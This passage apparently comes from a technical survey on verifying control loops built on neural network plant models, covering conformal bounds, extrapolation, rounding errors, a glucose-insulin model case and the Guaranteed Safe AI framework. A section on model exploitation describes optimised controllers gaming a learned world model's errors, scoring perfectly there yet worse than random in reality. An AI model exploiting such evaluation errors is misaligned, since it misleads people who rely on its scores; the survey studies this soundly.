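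The experiments used seven settings, including a simulated car task with 72 dimensions, far too many to cover with a grid. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, none of the five other safe-learning methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, while the new controllers' guarantee stayed high for at least 50. On the quadrotors, two of the other methods also had good guarantees over long horizons, but only because their controllers had learned to hover almost in place, which earned very little reward.

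The calibration trajectories are runs of the real loop, so the engineer can see whether any of them was unsafe. If all 1,000 stayed safe, the probability of an unsafe run is below 0.3% at 95% confidence. This calculation needs no plant model or reachable sets, and for a fixed controller and a fixed distribution of starting states, it gives a much stronger result than 82.9%. The conformal sets are still useful for identifying risky starting states and for checking a new set of unsafe states without new runs, and an approximate version of them can guide the training of the controller.

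### How a new controller breaks the guarantee

Conformal prediction assumes that new trajectories come from the same distribution as the calibration trajectories. A different controller changes that distribution because it takes the plant to different states and applies different inputs. Using a conformal error bound to design a new controller is circular, because the new controller depends on a bound that came from runs of the old one.

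Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give an example in which this destroys safety. The plant and the model are

plant: dx/dt = −(1 + x)u

model: dx/dt = u,

and the safe states are those with x at or above 0. The model has the effect of the input backwards. Suppose the calibration controller always applies u = −1. On the plant, x then grows from every starting state in [0, 1], so every run is safe. The model's error is 2 + x in size, and over runs lasting one time unit, 90% of them have a largest error of at most 1 + 1.9e ≈ 6.16.

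A safety filter that uses this bound, with a rate constant of 1 in the barrier condition, requires the model to satisfy u + x ≥ 6.16. It therefore changes the input from −1 to 6.16 − x, which the model predicts will push x up quickly. On the plant, this input pushes x down. Even from x = 1, the plant leaves the safe set after about 0.12 time units, so every run fails. While x is in [0, 1], the error is now between 12.3 and 15.5, at least twice the calibrated bound. The original bound was correct for the runs it came from, and a larger safety margin would have made the filter push x down harder.

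Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deal with this by changing the controller in stages. After each change they collect new calibration runs, and they limit the next change so that the largest error along a trajectory can rise only by a known amount. Adding that amount to the conformal bound gives a new bound that is valid for the next controller too. The amount depends on the new bound, so they have to solve for both together.

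For example, suppose the current controller uses a margin of 0.04, its runs give a conformal bound of 0.05, and changing the margin to r can raise the largest error by at most 0.5 · |r − 0.04|. The new margin has to satisfy

r = 0.05 + 0.5(r − 0.04),

which gives r = 0.06. If the error could rise by twice the change in the margin, no r would be large enough. The engineer also needs some reason to believe the limit on the rise. It concerns the unknown part of the plant in states that the old controller may never have visited, so an assumption much like a Lipschitz constant comes back in.

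The plant and its environment can change, as well as the controller. *When Environments Shift* (2026) points out that guarantees calibrated on the behaviour of other road users may no longer hold when traffic density or visibility differs. A worn bearing or a heavier load could likewise invalidate a guarantee about a plant model.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Assumption | Guarantee | Data needed |
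|---|---|---|---|
| Covering bound with known K_f | Deterministic plant, correct K_f, limited sensor error | Certain, for every pair in the domain | Grows exponentially with states and inputs, unless the domain is a small region around the data |
| Covering bound with estimated L | Deterministic plant, steepest slopes follow the assumed distribution | Chosen probability that the bound is valid for the whole domain | Enough to cover the domain, plus independent samples for L |
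| Conformal prediction, fixed controller | New runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs | Chosen probability for each new run | At least about 1/p runs, for any number of variables |
| Conformal prediction, changing controller | As above, plus a limit on how much a change can raise the error | Chosen probability for each new run | New runs after every change |

Only a covering bound with a correct K_f supports a robust claim with no probability attached, and the published examples are small. When L is estimated, the 97.5% probability applies once, to the estimate. If the estimate is too low, the bound may be wrong for the life of the machine. With conformal prediction, the risk applies to each run. A machine that makes 1,000 independent runs with a failure probability of 0.1 can exceed its error bound in about 100 of them. Not all of these would be accidents, because the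 plant can violate the bound and still stay safe. An engineer who wants at most one violation in those 1,000 runs on average needs p = 0.001 and at least 999 calibration runs with the final controller.

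## States and inputs outside the training data

A bound derived from measurements holds only where the measurements and the assumptions behind them apply. But a plant network returns a prediction for any state and input, and a verifier can bound that prediction anywhere. A proof can therefore cover states and inputs outside the training data without any indication of this in the result.

### How networks continue beyond their data

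A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, so along any ray from the origin it eventually becomes linear. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) found that this happens almost as soon as the ray leaves the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues fitted straight lines to trained networks' predictions outside the data, and R² was above 0.99 every time. For two-layer networks, they also proved how quickly the slope settles as the distance grows. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small training steps, but experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths gave the same result.

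Gravity pulls a pendulum's arm back with a strength proportional to sin θ, where θ is the angle from the bottom. Suppose a ReLU network fits this function perfectly up to 1 radian and then continues with the slope it has there, about 0.54. At the top (θ = π), the network predicts a pull of 2.0, while the true value is 0. At θ = 4, past the top, it predicts 2.46, while the true value is −0.76, because gravity now pulls the arm down the other side. A verifier using this model would conclude that the pendulum always swings back, however hard someone pushes it.

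The computed sets would also be tight, because the network is linear wherever no ReLU switches between active and inactive. Linear bounds are exact there and the solver has no cases to split, so the sets can be tightest in regions where the model had no training data.

Xu and colleagues' networks also failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. Networks with tanh activations extrapolated tanh well but not other functions. An engineer can avoid the error above by keeping the pendulum's sine term as known physics and training a network only for the friction, because the sine term remains correct at every angle.

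When a network has many inputs, its predictions can tend towards a constant as those inputs become less like the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found this in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, which tested networks on eight sets of images and text. The constant was close to the best guess that ignores the input, which for squared error is the average of the training targets. They also found exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool the network, and none of their networks was a plant model. If a next-state network did behave this way, every unfamiliar state would seem to jump to the average recorded state, and a verifier would report almost perfect stability.

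Calculations on the network cannot reveal model errors outside the training data, because two plants that agree on every recorded pair but differ elsewhere produce the same data, network and proof. Only an assumption about the plant can distinguish them, and the resulting error bound may grow quickly with distance from the samples. For example, if the plant and model both have Lipschitz constants of 2 and the measured error is 0.01, the covering bound is 2.01 at half a unit from the nearest sample.

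### Checking each step before taking the next

The usual response is to prove that the loop never leaves the validity domain D. Mathiesen and colleagues treat the error as a disturbance on the condition that x lies in D. An analyst has to prove this condition but can easily assume it by accident. Suppose the model loop is x' = 1.2x, the error is zero, D contains the states from 0 to 1, and the loop starts in [0.5, 0.9]. If the analyst gives the solver "x lies in D" as a constraint at every step, the solver discards each trajectory as soon as it leaves D. It then finds no state above 1.2 and reports that states above 2 are unreachable, although the model loop goes from 0.9 to 2.24 in five steps.

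A correct proof uses the induction described earlier, which checks before each step that every state in the current set, paired with its input, is in D. In the example, the set after one step is [0.6, 1.08], which is not inside D, so the proof stops there. It still covers the first step because the starting set passed the check.

The check can also fail because of how the analyst represents the state-input pairs. For u = −0.8x with x between 0 and 1, a box that contains every pair also contains (1, 0), which the controller never produces. If D has no data near (1, 0), the check fails because of a pair that never occurs. Linear bounds on u in terms of x avoid this, just as they avoid the growing intervals in a reachability computation.

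If the network predicts next states, the check that the state is in D covers only the sampling times, and so does the proof. With a neural ODE, the error bound applies to the rate of change, so the state has to stay in D throughout each sampling period. This is harder to check, because bounding the state over the period requires the error bound, which holds only while the state is in D.

The solution relies on the state moving continuously. The analyst guesses a set B inside D and proves that any trajectory that has stayed in B so far, with errors of up to ε, is strictly inside B. To leave B, a trajectory would first have to reach its edge. But it would have stayed in B until then, so it would also have to be strictly inside B, which is a contradiction.

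Shen and Chou test their remainder intervals similarly, but without a model error. In the earlier example, dx/dt = −x with starting states from 0 to 1, the guess was a remainder of ±0.01 over 0.1 time units. Allowing an error of up to 0.02 in the rate widens the new remainder by 0.002 in each direction, to [−0.003, 0.008], which still fits inside the guess. The enclosure runs from −0.01 to 1.01, and D has to contain all of it.

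### Familiar states, familiar inputs, unfamiliar pairs

D is a set of pairs, and recordings made under one controller may contain few of the pairs that another controller produces. Take the plant x' = 1.3x + u, and suppose an engineer records it in states from −1 to 1 under the controller u = −0.5x. Every recorded transition then satisfies x' = 0.8x. The model

f̂(x, u) = 0.3x − u

fits these data exactly, since 0.3x + 0.5x = 0.8x, but it has the effect of the input backwards. On this model, the new controller u = 0.3x brings every state to 0 in one step. On the plant, it gives x' = 1.6x, so a state of 0.5 moves to 0.8 and then to 1.28.

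The new controller gives inputs between −0.3 and 0.3 for states between −1 and 1. The recordings cover both ranges, so checking states and inputs separately would not reveal a problem. But the two controllers share only one state-input pair, (0, 0).

Xu and colleagues prove that a ReLU network, under the same idealised training, learns a linear function everywhere if it has enough data and the data extend in every direction from the origin. Recordings on the single line u = −0.5x do not meet this condition. One transition off the line would show that the model is wrong, because from x = 0.5 with no input, the plant moves to 0.65 and the model predicts 0.15. The engineer can record such transitions by adding random variation to the inputs, if the plant can tolerate it.

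### Why optimisation finds the model's errors

A designer optimizing a controller on the wrong model above would choose u = 0.3x, because no other controller brings that model's state to 0 faster. Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning, which trains controllers on learned plant models, call this problem model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) still describes it as the field's central vulnerability.

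Choosing the controller with the highest predicted score is enough to make that prediction too high on average. Suppose 1,000 controllers are equally good, and the model's errors in predicting their scores are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest prediction is then about 3.2 too high on average. Optimisation can make the overestimate larger. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), it can push a controller to states and actions outside the data where the model wrongly predicts a good outcome.

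*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) gives an extreme case from a video game. Controllers trained inside one version of a learned model got the perfect score of 2,100 most of the time in that model, but did worse in the real game than a controller that acts at random. The paper's remedy is to predict a distribution of outcomes instead of a single one, which makes the model's errors harder to exploit.

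Optimizing a controller against a learned model does not always exploit the model's errors. In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), the predicted and real scores of a simulated hopping robot were highly correlated when training simulated only short stretches in the model. Across the tasks, the model tended to predict scores that were too low. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and real scores on a two-link pendulum swing-up task, in ten test runs for each of three training runs, and suggests that this is due to a short horizon and replanning at every step. Verification often requires a long horizon and a fixed controller instead.

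*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a model with low prediction error can still rank two controllers in the wrong order.

Searching for a controller that passes verification also means optimising on the model. Wu and colleagues train a controller until its reachable sets on a fixed plant network avoid the unsafe states. This could in principle steer the system into regions where the network is simple and wrong. The containment check guards against this if ε is a guaranteed error bound on D, because the enlarged reachable sets allow for any model error within D, and the proof fails if they leave D.

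### Glucose models with the effect of insulin reversed

An artificial pancreas measures the blood glucose of a patient with type 1 diabetes, predicts how it will change, and delivers insulin to lower it. In *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020) trained networks on clinical trial data to predict glucose an hour ahead from seven glucose readings and seven insulin doses from the previous half hour.

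Patients often take a large dose of insulin just before a meal, and the meal then raises their glucose. If the network's inputs include the dose but not the meal, the network can learn to predict that insulin raises glucose. Kushner and colleagues removed sequences with a meal between the last input and the prediction, but this did not solve the problem.

To check the response, they give two copies of the network the same inputs, except that one dose is up to 0.1 units larger in the second copy. A mixed-integer program then maximises the second copy's prediction minus the first's. If the maximum is zero or less, extra insulin at that time never raises the prediction. They repeat this for each of the seven doses. The program covers all glucose histories between 40 and 400 mg/dL that change by at most 25 mg/dL between readings.

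| Model | Root-mean-square error | Predictions within 20% | Extra insulin can raise the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1: two layers of 8 neurons | 46 mg/dL | 63% | Yes |
| M2: separate first layers for glucose and insulin | 47 mg/dL | 62% | Yes |
| M3: as M2, with restricted weights | 46 mg/dL | 61% | No |
| Assume that glucose stays the same | 56 mg/dL | 58% | Not applicable |

The three networks are almost equally accurate, but in M2 an extra 0.1 units of insulin can raise predicted glucose by about 25 mg/dL. In one counterexample, a real patient's glucose readings fall from 81 to 43 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. Raising one earlier dose from 0.21 to 0.31 units raises the predicted glucose from 181 to 208 mg/dL. A controller relying on this model could give more insulin to a patient who needs sugar, risking coma or death.

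The program's histories can be unrealistic, so Kushner and colleagues repeated the check with 10,800 recorded histories. The worst violations were almost as large as those from the program's histories.

M3 prevents the reversal by constraining the signs of its weights. The weights from the insulin inputs to the first layer are never positive, and the later weights on those paths are never negative. Extra insulin can therefore only lower a first-layer neuron's output or leave it unchanged, and the later layers preserve that direction. After each training update, the algorithm sets any weight with the wrong sign to zero.

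This guarantee holds for every input, including those outside the training data, because it comes from physiology. It covers only the direction of the response, so M3 could still predict far too small an effect, or none. M3's typical error is also as large as M1's. A proof about the patient would still need a bound on the model's error.

The violations occurred within the recorded ranges. The largest recorded dose was 5.17 units, and extending the check to 10 units did not change the worst case. But 98% of the recorded insulin values were below 0.1 units, and only 6% of the glucose readings were below 70 mg/dL. The violations were smallest at high glucose levels, where the data contain many doses taken without food to correct a high reading. A domain bounded by the smallest and largest recorded values can therefore include regions where the model is badly wrong.

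### Keeping the loop near its data

Restricting the controller to D gives the strongest guarantee. The planners by Knuth et al. and Chou et al. do this with a region around the training data. If the error bound is certain to hold on that region, the containment check gives a robust claim. However, the restriction makes some tasks impossible. For example, if the training data come from two separate regions, no permitted path leads from one to the other.

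A planner that is penalised for leaving the training data can still do so, because it balances the penalty against its other objectives. Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, trained a model of a car without data from a circle 1 metre in radius. When they penalised distance from the recorded data, the car took a longer path that stayed within the data, and the model's prediction errors fell, though a penalty alone does not prove that the control loop is safe.

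MOReL, a reinforcement learning method from 2020, sends the simulated system to a state it cannot leave whenever the model is too uncertain. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, this gives strong guarantees on how far the resulting controller falls short of the best one. The guarantees cover performance and depend on how accurate the uncertainty estimate is.

An ensemble provides one such estimate. The engineer trains several networks on the same data from different initial weights and treats disagreement between their predictions as a warning. For the plant x' = 1.3x + u, the networks might divide the effect between x and u differently and so make different predictions under the new controller. But the networks can also make the same error, so the amount of disagreement does not bound the error. ReLU networks trained on pendulum angles up to 1 radian would probably all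 extrapolate with a similar slope beyond that range, and glucose networks trained on the same patients could all predict that insulin raises glucose.

If no uncertainty estimate is available, *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) suggests modelling the distribution of the training data and constraining the optimisation to it. Requiring a minimum density for each state-input pair excludes unfamiliar combinations and gaps in the middle of the data, which separate limits on each variable would not. Turning density into an error bound still requires an assumption about the plant, because a model can be wrong even where data is dense. M1 and M2, for example, reversed the effect of insulin even at high glucose levels, where there were many recordings.

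### Planning beyond the data

Srinivasan and colleagues let the plant temporarily enter states outside the model's training data. Their controller uses a neural plant model to plan 15 steps ahead, applies the first input, then plans again. Around each plan it computes a tube that should contain the plant's states, and it keeps the whole tube clear of obstacles.

A weighted form of conformal prediction determines the width of the tube. Each calibration example has weight ρ^r, where r is its distance from the planned state and input and ρ is at most 1. When ρ is below 1, nearby examples count more. As in *Pixels to Proofs*, a second network predicts the error's shape, and calibration sets its size. After every step, the controller adds the newly observed error to the calibration set.

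The tube may not widen enough when the plant moves outside the data. The scale of the second network's output cancels out in the calibration, so the boundary of a finite error region always passes through one of the recorded errors, and the region cannot contain a new error larger than all of them. Far enough from the data, the bound becomes infinite. With the failure rate used in the experiments (0.1/15 per step), this happens when the calibration weights add up to less than 149.

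Srinivasan and colleagues trained a car model on two strips of ground and ran the car in the area between them, where an unfamiliar effect pulled its steering towards an obstacle. Just after the car entered this area, the prediction errors fell outside the regions computed to bound them. They moved back inside as the car collected new data, and did so sooner when the original calibration set was smaller.

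Other experiments compared the method with a planner that ignores model error and with a simpler version whose error region is a ball. Each planner made ten runs per task.

| Task | No error bound | Ball | Shaped region | Time per step, no bound and shaped region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, inside the data | 10 successes | 10 | 10 | 53 and 127 ms |
| Car, crossing a gap in the data | 8 | 9 | 10 | 54 and 130 ms |
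| Quadcopter, passing an obstacle | 4 | no result | 8 | 63 and 222 ms |

The quadcopter has 12 state variables. Its training data included no points within 0.2 metres of the obstacle, where a force absent from the data pulled the quadcopter down. The improvement from 4 to 8 successes is encouraging, but a difference at least this large would occur about 17% of the time if the two planners were equally good.

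The theorem subtracts an allowance for the difference between the calibration errors and the errors on the planned path. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that the error's distribution changes at most in proportion to distance. They measure this change by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For a deterministic plant and a fixed network, the error at each point is a single value. If the errors at two points differ, the total variation distance between their distributions is 1, however close the points are, so the assumption makes sense only if there is some source of randomness.

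In the car experiments, the extra steering effect also starts abruptly at the edge of the data. The successful runs there are evidence that the controller's caution and use of new data work, but they do not follow from the theorem. Even without distribution shift, the guaranteed probability of success falls to zero after 150 plans, because it comes from adding up the failure probabilities of successive plans.

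## What the proof says about the physical system

A proof about a machine depends on assumptions about its sensors, timing and surroundings, as well as on calculations with the two networks. Published theorems often state only some of these assumptions and leave the others in the problem description.

### One theorem with all its premises

Suppose that x in the one-number loop is the position of a carriage on a rail, in metres. The controller reads x every 0.1 seconds and applies u = −0.8x, and the plant network predicts x' = x + u + 0.3 ReLU(x). The theorem needs six premises:

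1. At the first reading, the carriage is between 0 and 1.
2. Every reading equals the true position, and the motor applies exactly the input −0.8x.
3. The input takes effect at the moment of the reading and stays constant until the next one.
4. From any position between −0.1 and 1, under the controller's input, the next position differs from the network's prediction by at most 0.05.
5. Every set in the proof lies between −0.1 and 1.
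6. The verifier's arithmetic never makes a set too small.

The proof shows that every reading after the first lies between −0.0625 and 0.55. The first step leaves the carriage in [−0.05, 0.55]. From anywhere in [−0.0625, 0.55], the model predicts a position in [−0.0125, 0.275], and an error of up to 0.05 widens this to [−0.0625, 0.325]. The carriage is therefore still inside [−0.0625, 0.55], and the same argument applies to every later reading. The proof does not cover the positions between readings.

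The proof does not need to assume that a function f determines the next position from x and u, because the fourth premise limits the error whatever its cause. But an engineer who derives that limit from samples has to assume that x and u describe everything relevant. For example, tests with an empty carriage are weak evidence about the error with a loaded one. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) names payloads and wind among the disturbances that can compromise the safety of an aerial vehicle whose guarantee comes from a model.

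| Premise | Status | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Measured | Someone places the carriage at 1.2 |
| Position and input describe everything relevant | Assumed | A heavy load makes the carriage overshoot |
| Exact readings and inputs | Measured in tests, then assumed | The position sensor slips on its shaft |
| Timing | Measured in tests, then assumed | A command arrives one period late |
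| Model error | Proved from equations, or measured at samples and extended by an assumption | A worn stretch of rail lies between two test points |
| Sets stay in the validity domain | Proved | A set reaches 1.05 and the proof stops |
| Correct arithmetic | Usually assumed, but provable | Rounding cuts a reachable state out of a set |

Even a small sensor error can matter. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.01, the input can be wrong by 0.008, and the carriage can reach 0.558 after one step. An engineer can account for this by adding 0.008 to the error bound and accepting a higher limit. A late command is worse because it can make the theorem inapplicable. According to the model, a carriage at position 1 with no input moves to 1.3, which is outside the validity domain.

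If a controller relies on a neural network to interpret camera images, the proof needs an error bound for that network too. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) computes high-probability reachable sets for such loops when the plant's dynamics are known. It contrasts this with a method by Hashemi and colleagues, who learn a network for unknown dynamics and compute high-confidence reachable sets from it. A loop with both a perception network and unknown dynamics needs both bounds, and their failure probabilities add up. If each bound can fail in 5% of runs, the combined guarantee covers 90% of runs.

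Shen and Chou use a box around the starting state to represent sensing errors, modelling errors and outside disturbances, but this box covers only an error that happens once. If the carriage starts at 0 and an error moves it to 0.05, the model predicts 0.025 after one step and 0.0125 after two. But an error of 0.05 at every step can push the carriage towards 0.1. Frequent replanning from new measurements reduces the effect of these repeated errors, but the later sets in each plan can still be too small.

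### Conditional and probabilistic safety

The carriage theorem is a robust claim, so it proves only that the carriage is safe if the theorem's premises hold. This is weaker than calling the carriage "safe" without qualification, which an engineer would naturally take to mean that it never enters an unsafe state.

A third kind of statement is "safe with probability at least p over the data". The probability is over drawing the calibration data and a new run together. The statement has its own premises, usually that the new run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs, and p does not include the chance that those premises are false. Suppose p is 95% and an engineer is 80% confident in the premises. The theorem then supports an overall probability of safety of only 0.8 · 0.95 = 76%, because it gives no information about what happens when the premises are false.

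The abstract of *Neural Barriers* first states that the method "guarantees safety at all time" under unknown, time-varying disturbances, then describes the guarantee as one "with a probability bound", under smoothness assumptions on the model and the trajectory. The second description is the one to rely on. The method updates a neural ODE as data arrive, uses conformal prediction to measure the update's uncertainty, and makes the driving more cautious when that uncertainty is high.

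Researchers disagree about how often the distribution premise holds in a feedback loop. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, write that data from feedback control often violate exchangeability, the condition that reordering the calibration and test examples would not change their joint distribution. All three also co-wrote *Pixels to Proofs*, whose theorem assumes exchangeability. There they calibrate on recordings that resemble the planner's runs, which makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it.

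### Trials on physical machines

Shen and Chou also ran their block-pushing task on a Kuka iiwa, an industrial robot arm. The planner ran at about 10 Hz, or 5 Hz when it also refined each plan by gradient descent. They describe the hardware evaluation as "qualitative", and their guarantees cover only the learned model. The trial shows that a computer can calculate reachable sets fast enough to control a real arm. They do not report how often the block left the computed sets, so the trial is weak evidence about the accuracy of those sets.

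Nath and colleagues compared a physical robot's motion with its computed reachable sets. In their method, a large planner proposes a path, and a controller with at most 100 neurons steers the robot along it. The verifier analyses only the small controller and the plant model. For the hardware test, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro planned paths for a wheeled robot from a picture of the scene and a written instruction. One task was to reach a goal without a collision, and the other was to drive over a food item on the way and avoid everything else. The robot stayed inside its computed sets in both runs. This is weak evidence, because a robot that left its sets in half of all runs would still have a one in four chance of staying inside them twice in a row.

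The wheeled robot's sets also do not appear to come from a neural plant model. Nath and colleagues report results with learned plant models only in simulation. They trained each network on transitions from textbook equations, then verified it together with a neural controller over 100 steps. For a model of a wheeled vehicle, computing the sets took 101 seconds with the equations and 52 seconds with the network. For a quadcopter moving in a plane, it took 123 seconds with the equations and 60 seconds with the network, even though the analysis with the network divided the starting set into 25 pieces instead of four. These are two of the few direct comparisons between equations and networks in a feedback loop.

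Since the equations were available, Nath and colleagues could have computed a bound on the model's error and added it to the disturbance their method already allows for. They do not report doing this, so the sets they computed with the network are guaranteed only for the network.

*Pixels to Proofs* tested a learned plant model on hardware, but only with the basic planner, which computes no reachable sets and so gives no safety guarantee. In one trial, two robot arms stretched a rope to match a goal image in 40 planning steps, and in another they moved it forward. The planner with safety guarantees was tested only in simulation, where it avoided an obstacle in all 35 rope tasks and kept a gripper below a height limit in 33 of 35 cube-moving tasks. Even with 35 successes in 35 tasks, the failure rate could still be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence.

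| Hardware trial | Neural plant model | Safety sets | Comparison with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Chou: arm pushing a block | Yes | Yes | Pictures of one run |
| Nath and colleagues: wheeled robot | Apparently not | Yes | Robot stayed inside in two tasks |
| *Pixels to Proofs*: two arms and a rope | Yes | No | Distance to the goal only |

Each of these trials therefore leaves out part of what a test of the full argument would need.

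Most other experiments, including those by Dai and colleagues and by Dutta and colleagues, use a simulator as the "true" plant. Kushner and colleagues used data from real patients but did not run a controller on anyone.

A simulator can reveal a bad model error bound or a set that is too small. It cannot test most of the other premises, because they are built into the simulation. The simulated state is known exactly, commands arrive on time and parts do not wear, unless someone adds measurement error, delays or wear.

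Engineers can learn more from a hardware test by recording every state and input and comparing each next state with the network's prediction than by only counting successful runs. For example, if the carriage is at 0.5 and the network predicts that it will move to 0.25, a reading of 0.32 disproves an error bound of 0.05, even if the run ends safely. A run of 100 steps gives 100 such checks. The same comparison can run during normal operation and stop the machine when the error exceeds the bound, but it detects a violation only after the step in which it occurs.

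### Counterexamples that the plant cannot reproduce

A property proved only for the model can fail on the plant, and the plant may be unable to reproduce a violation found in the model. Both can happen even when the model is accurate to within 0.05. From starting positions between 0 and 1, the carriage model reaches at most 0.5 after one step. If the real carriage moves from x to 0.54x, a proof that the model stays below 0.52 is correct, but the carriage can reach 0.54. If the carriage instead moves to 0.46x and the limit is 0.48, the model violates the limit from x = 1, but the carriage stays below it.

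Adding a valid error bound to the proof solves only the first problem. The proof then covers both carriages, but it can still fail because the bound allows errors that never occur in the plant. Such failures become more common as the bound grows.

If a verifier uses over-approximations, a failed proof may not contain a counterexample. In a quadcopter simulation by Nath and colleagues, the computed set of states overlapped an obstacle. Because that set can include states that the quadcopter never reaches, the overlap alone doesn't certify that a collision is possible, although they say it does. Seven of a million random simulations did end in a collision, which is better evidence. The computed set was still useful, because a few thousand simulations would probably have found no collisions.

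An engineer can interpret a counterexample by replaying it, first on the networks themselves. If the model loop does not reach the unsafe state from the given starting state, the counterexample comes from the verifier's approximations, and splitting the problem further may remove it. Sherlock, the range-finding tool of Dutta and colleagues, helps here because it returns, for each bound it reports, an input at which the network's output comes within a given tolerance of that bound.

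The second replay uses the plant, preferably with the obstacle removed or the limit set lower than the real danger. There are three main outcomes:

- The plant also reaches the unsafe state. The controller is at fault and has to change.
- The plant departs from the prediction by more than the error bound. The bound is wrong, and the first step with too large an error is a useful new training example. The engineer can also retrain the model to be more accurate in the variables that affect safety, as Ma and colleagues do.
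- The plant stays within the error bound and remains safe. The counterexample may be spurious, but one run can't establish this, because a slightly different start or disturbance might still be unsafe.

Replaying a single transition is often enough and is less risky than replaying a whole trajectory. The engineer puts the plant in the state just before the suspicious step, applies the same input and measures the result.

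Published training methods rarely include this second replay. Dutta and colleagues list as a limitation that their work has no way to turn failed proofs into test cases for training. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* does use counterexamples in training, but only to retrain the controller and the Lyapunov network. The plant network stays fixed after the first training phase, so a counterexample caused by an error in that network changes the controller without correcting the model.

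### Rounding errors and faulty algorithms

The theorems treat networks as functions of real numbers, but computers round. In single precision, the format common on graphics processors, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. Take the network

g(x) = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216.

For x between 0 and 1, the network's exact output is x, but a computer working in single precision returns 0. A verifier that uses the same arithmetic without allowing for rounding would report that the output never exceeds 0. Trained networks seldom contain numbers that cause errors this large. Ordinary rounding errors are tiny and matter mainly when a proof has almost no margin or a long calculation magnifies them.

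Interval arithmetic with outward rounding solves this problem. It rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the computed interval always contains the exact result. This makes the calculation slower and the bounds slightly wider. Tanaka and Yatabe use this kind of arithmetic for their networks that enclose the solutions of differential equations.

Numerical failures are dangerous when they make a computed set too small, but some do not affect soundness. Shen and Chou tested immrax, another tool for computing reachable sets, on a quadrotor. Up to 95% of its sets had infinite volume because numbers grew too large for the computer to represent. An infinite set is useless for a proof, but it contains every reachable state, so nobody would mistake it for evidence of safety.

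Solvers also work with tolerances. If the SMT solver dReal answers "unsatisfiable", no counterexample exists. If it answers "δ-satisfiable", a counterexample exists after dReal has loosened the conditions by a small amount δ, so the original conditions may still hold. The tolerance can therefore cause a false alarm but not a false proof. Mixed-integer solvers need more care because they usually stop when the largest value they have found is close to their upper bound on all values. A proof must use the upper bound. If the two values are 0.5499 and 0.5501, the solver has not shown that the loop stays below 0.55.

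The stability check that Dutta and colleagues print omits the states at intermediate steps, so it can approve a loop that keeps leaving the target. For example, let the next state be x' = 1.1 − x, start at 0.1, and take the states from −0.3 to 0.3 as the target. The state alternates between 0.1 and 1, so it is outside the target at every second step. The printed algorithm first tries k = l = 1 and fails, because the state after one step is 1. With k = l = 2 it checks only steps 2 and 4, where the state is 0.1, and returns "proved". The software may include the missing check, but a reader who implemented the algorithm as printed would get a false proof, even with exact arithmetic.

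The machine's arithmetic can also differ from the verifier's. A controller on a small chip may round its outputs to save memory. If it rounds the carriage's input to the nearest multiple of 0.02, the input can be off by up to 0.01, and the proof has to add 0.01 to the error bound. The plant network doesn't run the machine, but rounding can make two versions of it differ. If an engineer measures the error of one version and verifies the other, the error bound has to include the difference between them.

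### Plant models that work from images

*Pixels to Proofs* gives a formal guarantee for a plant model that works on camera images compressed into short lists of numbers. The state is the current list and its latest change, which together contain 10 numbers in the simulated reaching task and 24 in the cube and rope tasks. The guarantee is that over a planning horizon, the state and inputs stay inside their computed tubes with probability at least 1 − δ.

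This guarantee has three premises. The errors at each step must be exchangeable with the calibration errors. The error regions that the planner uses must contain the calibrated regions at the states the robot actually visits. The feedback controller must be robust for a linear approximation of the plant network around the plan. The proof treats the robot as following this linear approximation with bounded errors. Because the plant network is nonlinear, the proof also needs an allowance for the approximation error, but the theorem does not state one.

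Calibration requires data held back from training, but according to the appendix, the calibration set comes from the same expert recordings used to train the models. If the plant network was trained on the same transitions, its errors on them would probably be smaller than on new ones, and the bound would be too low.

Staying inside the tube also doesn't quite guarantee safety. Another network classifies compressed states as safe or unsafe, using a threshold set by a separate conformal calculation. If a new image of an unsafe state is drawn from the same distribution as the calibration images, the probability that the network classifies it as safe is at most about δ. But the planner searches for states that the network classifies as safe, so it can select misclassified unsafe states more often than random sampling would.

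Robotics researchers also use much larger video models, which predict what a robot's camera would see, to evaluate controllers without running the robot. The theorem in *Pixels to Proofs* does not apply to these models as it stands, because it covers only a few dozen numbers and a small prediction network. Nath and colleagues describe reachability tools that give hard guarantees for controllers with a few hundred neurons, but analysing every neuron of a video model would be far beyond those tools.

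A statistical guarantee for a video model is possible in principle because it requires no analysis of the network. Suppose an engineer draws 300 combinations of controller and task at random and runs each one both in the video model and on the robot. If the video model never predicts a safe run where the real run is unsafe, the probability of such a mistake is below 1%, at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to new combinations drawn in the same way. It would not cover a controller optimised inside the video model, and optimising controllers is one of the main reasons for having such a model.

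### The dispute over world models

In 2024, Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and colleagues proposed the Guaranteed Safe AI framework. Its three core components are a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in the world model. The carriage theorem has the same structure on a small scale. The plant network and its error bound are the world model, and the 0.55-metre limit is the specification.

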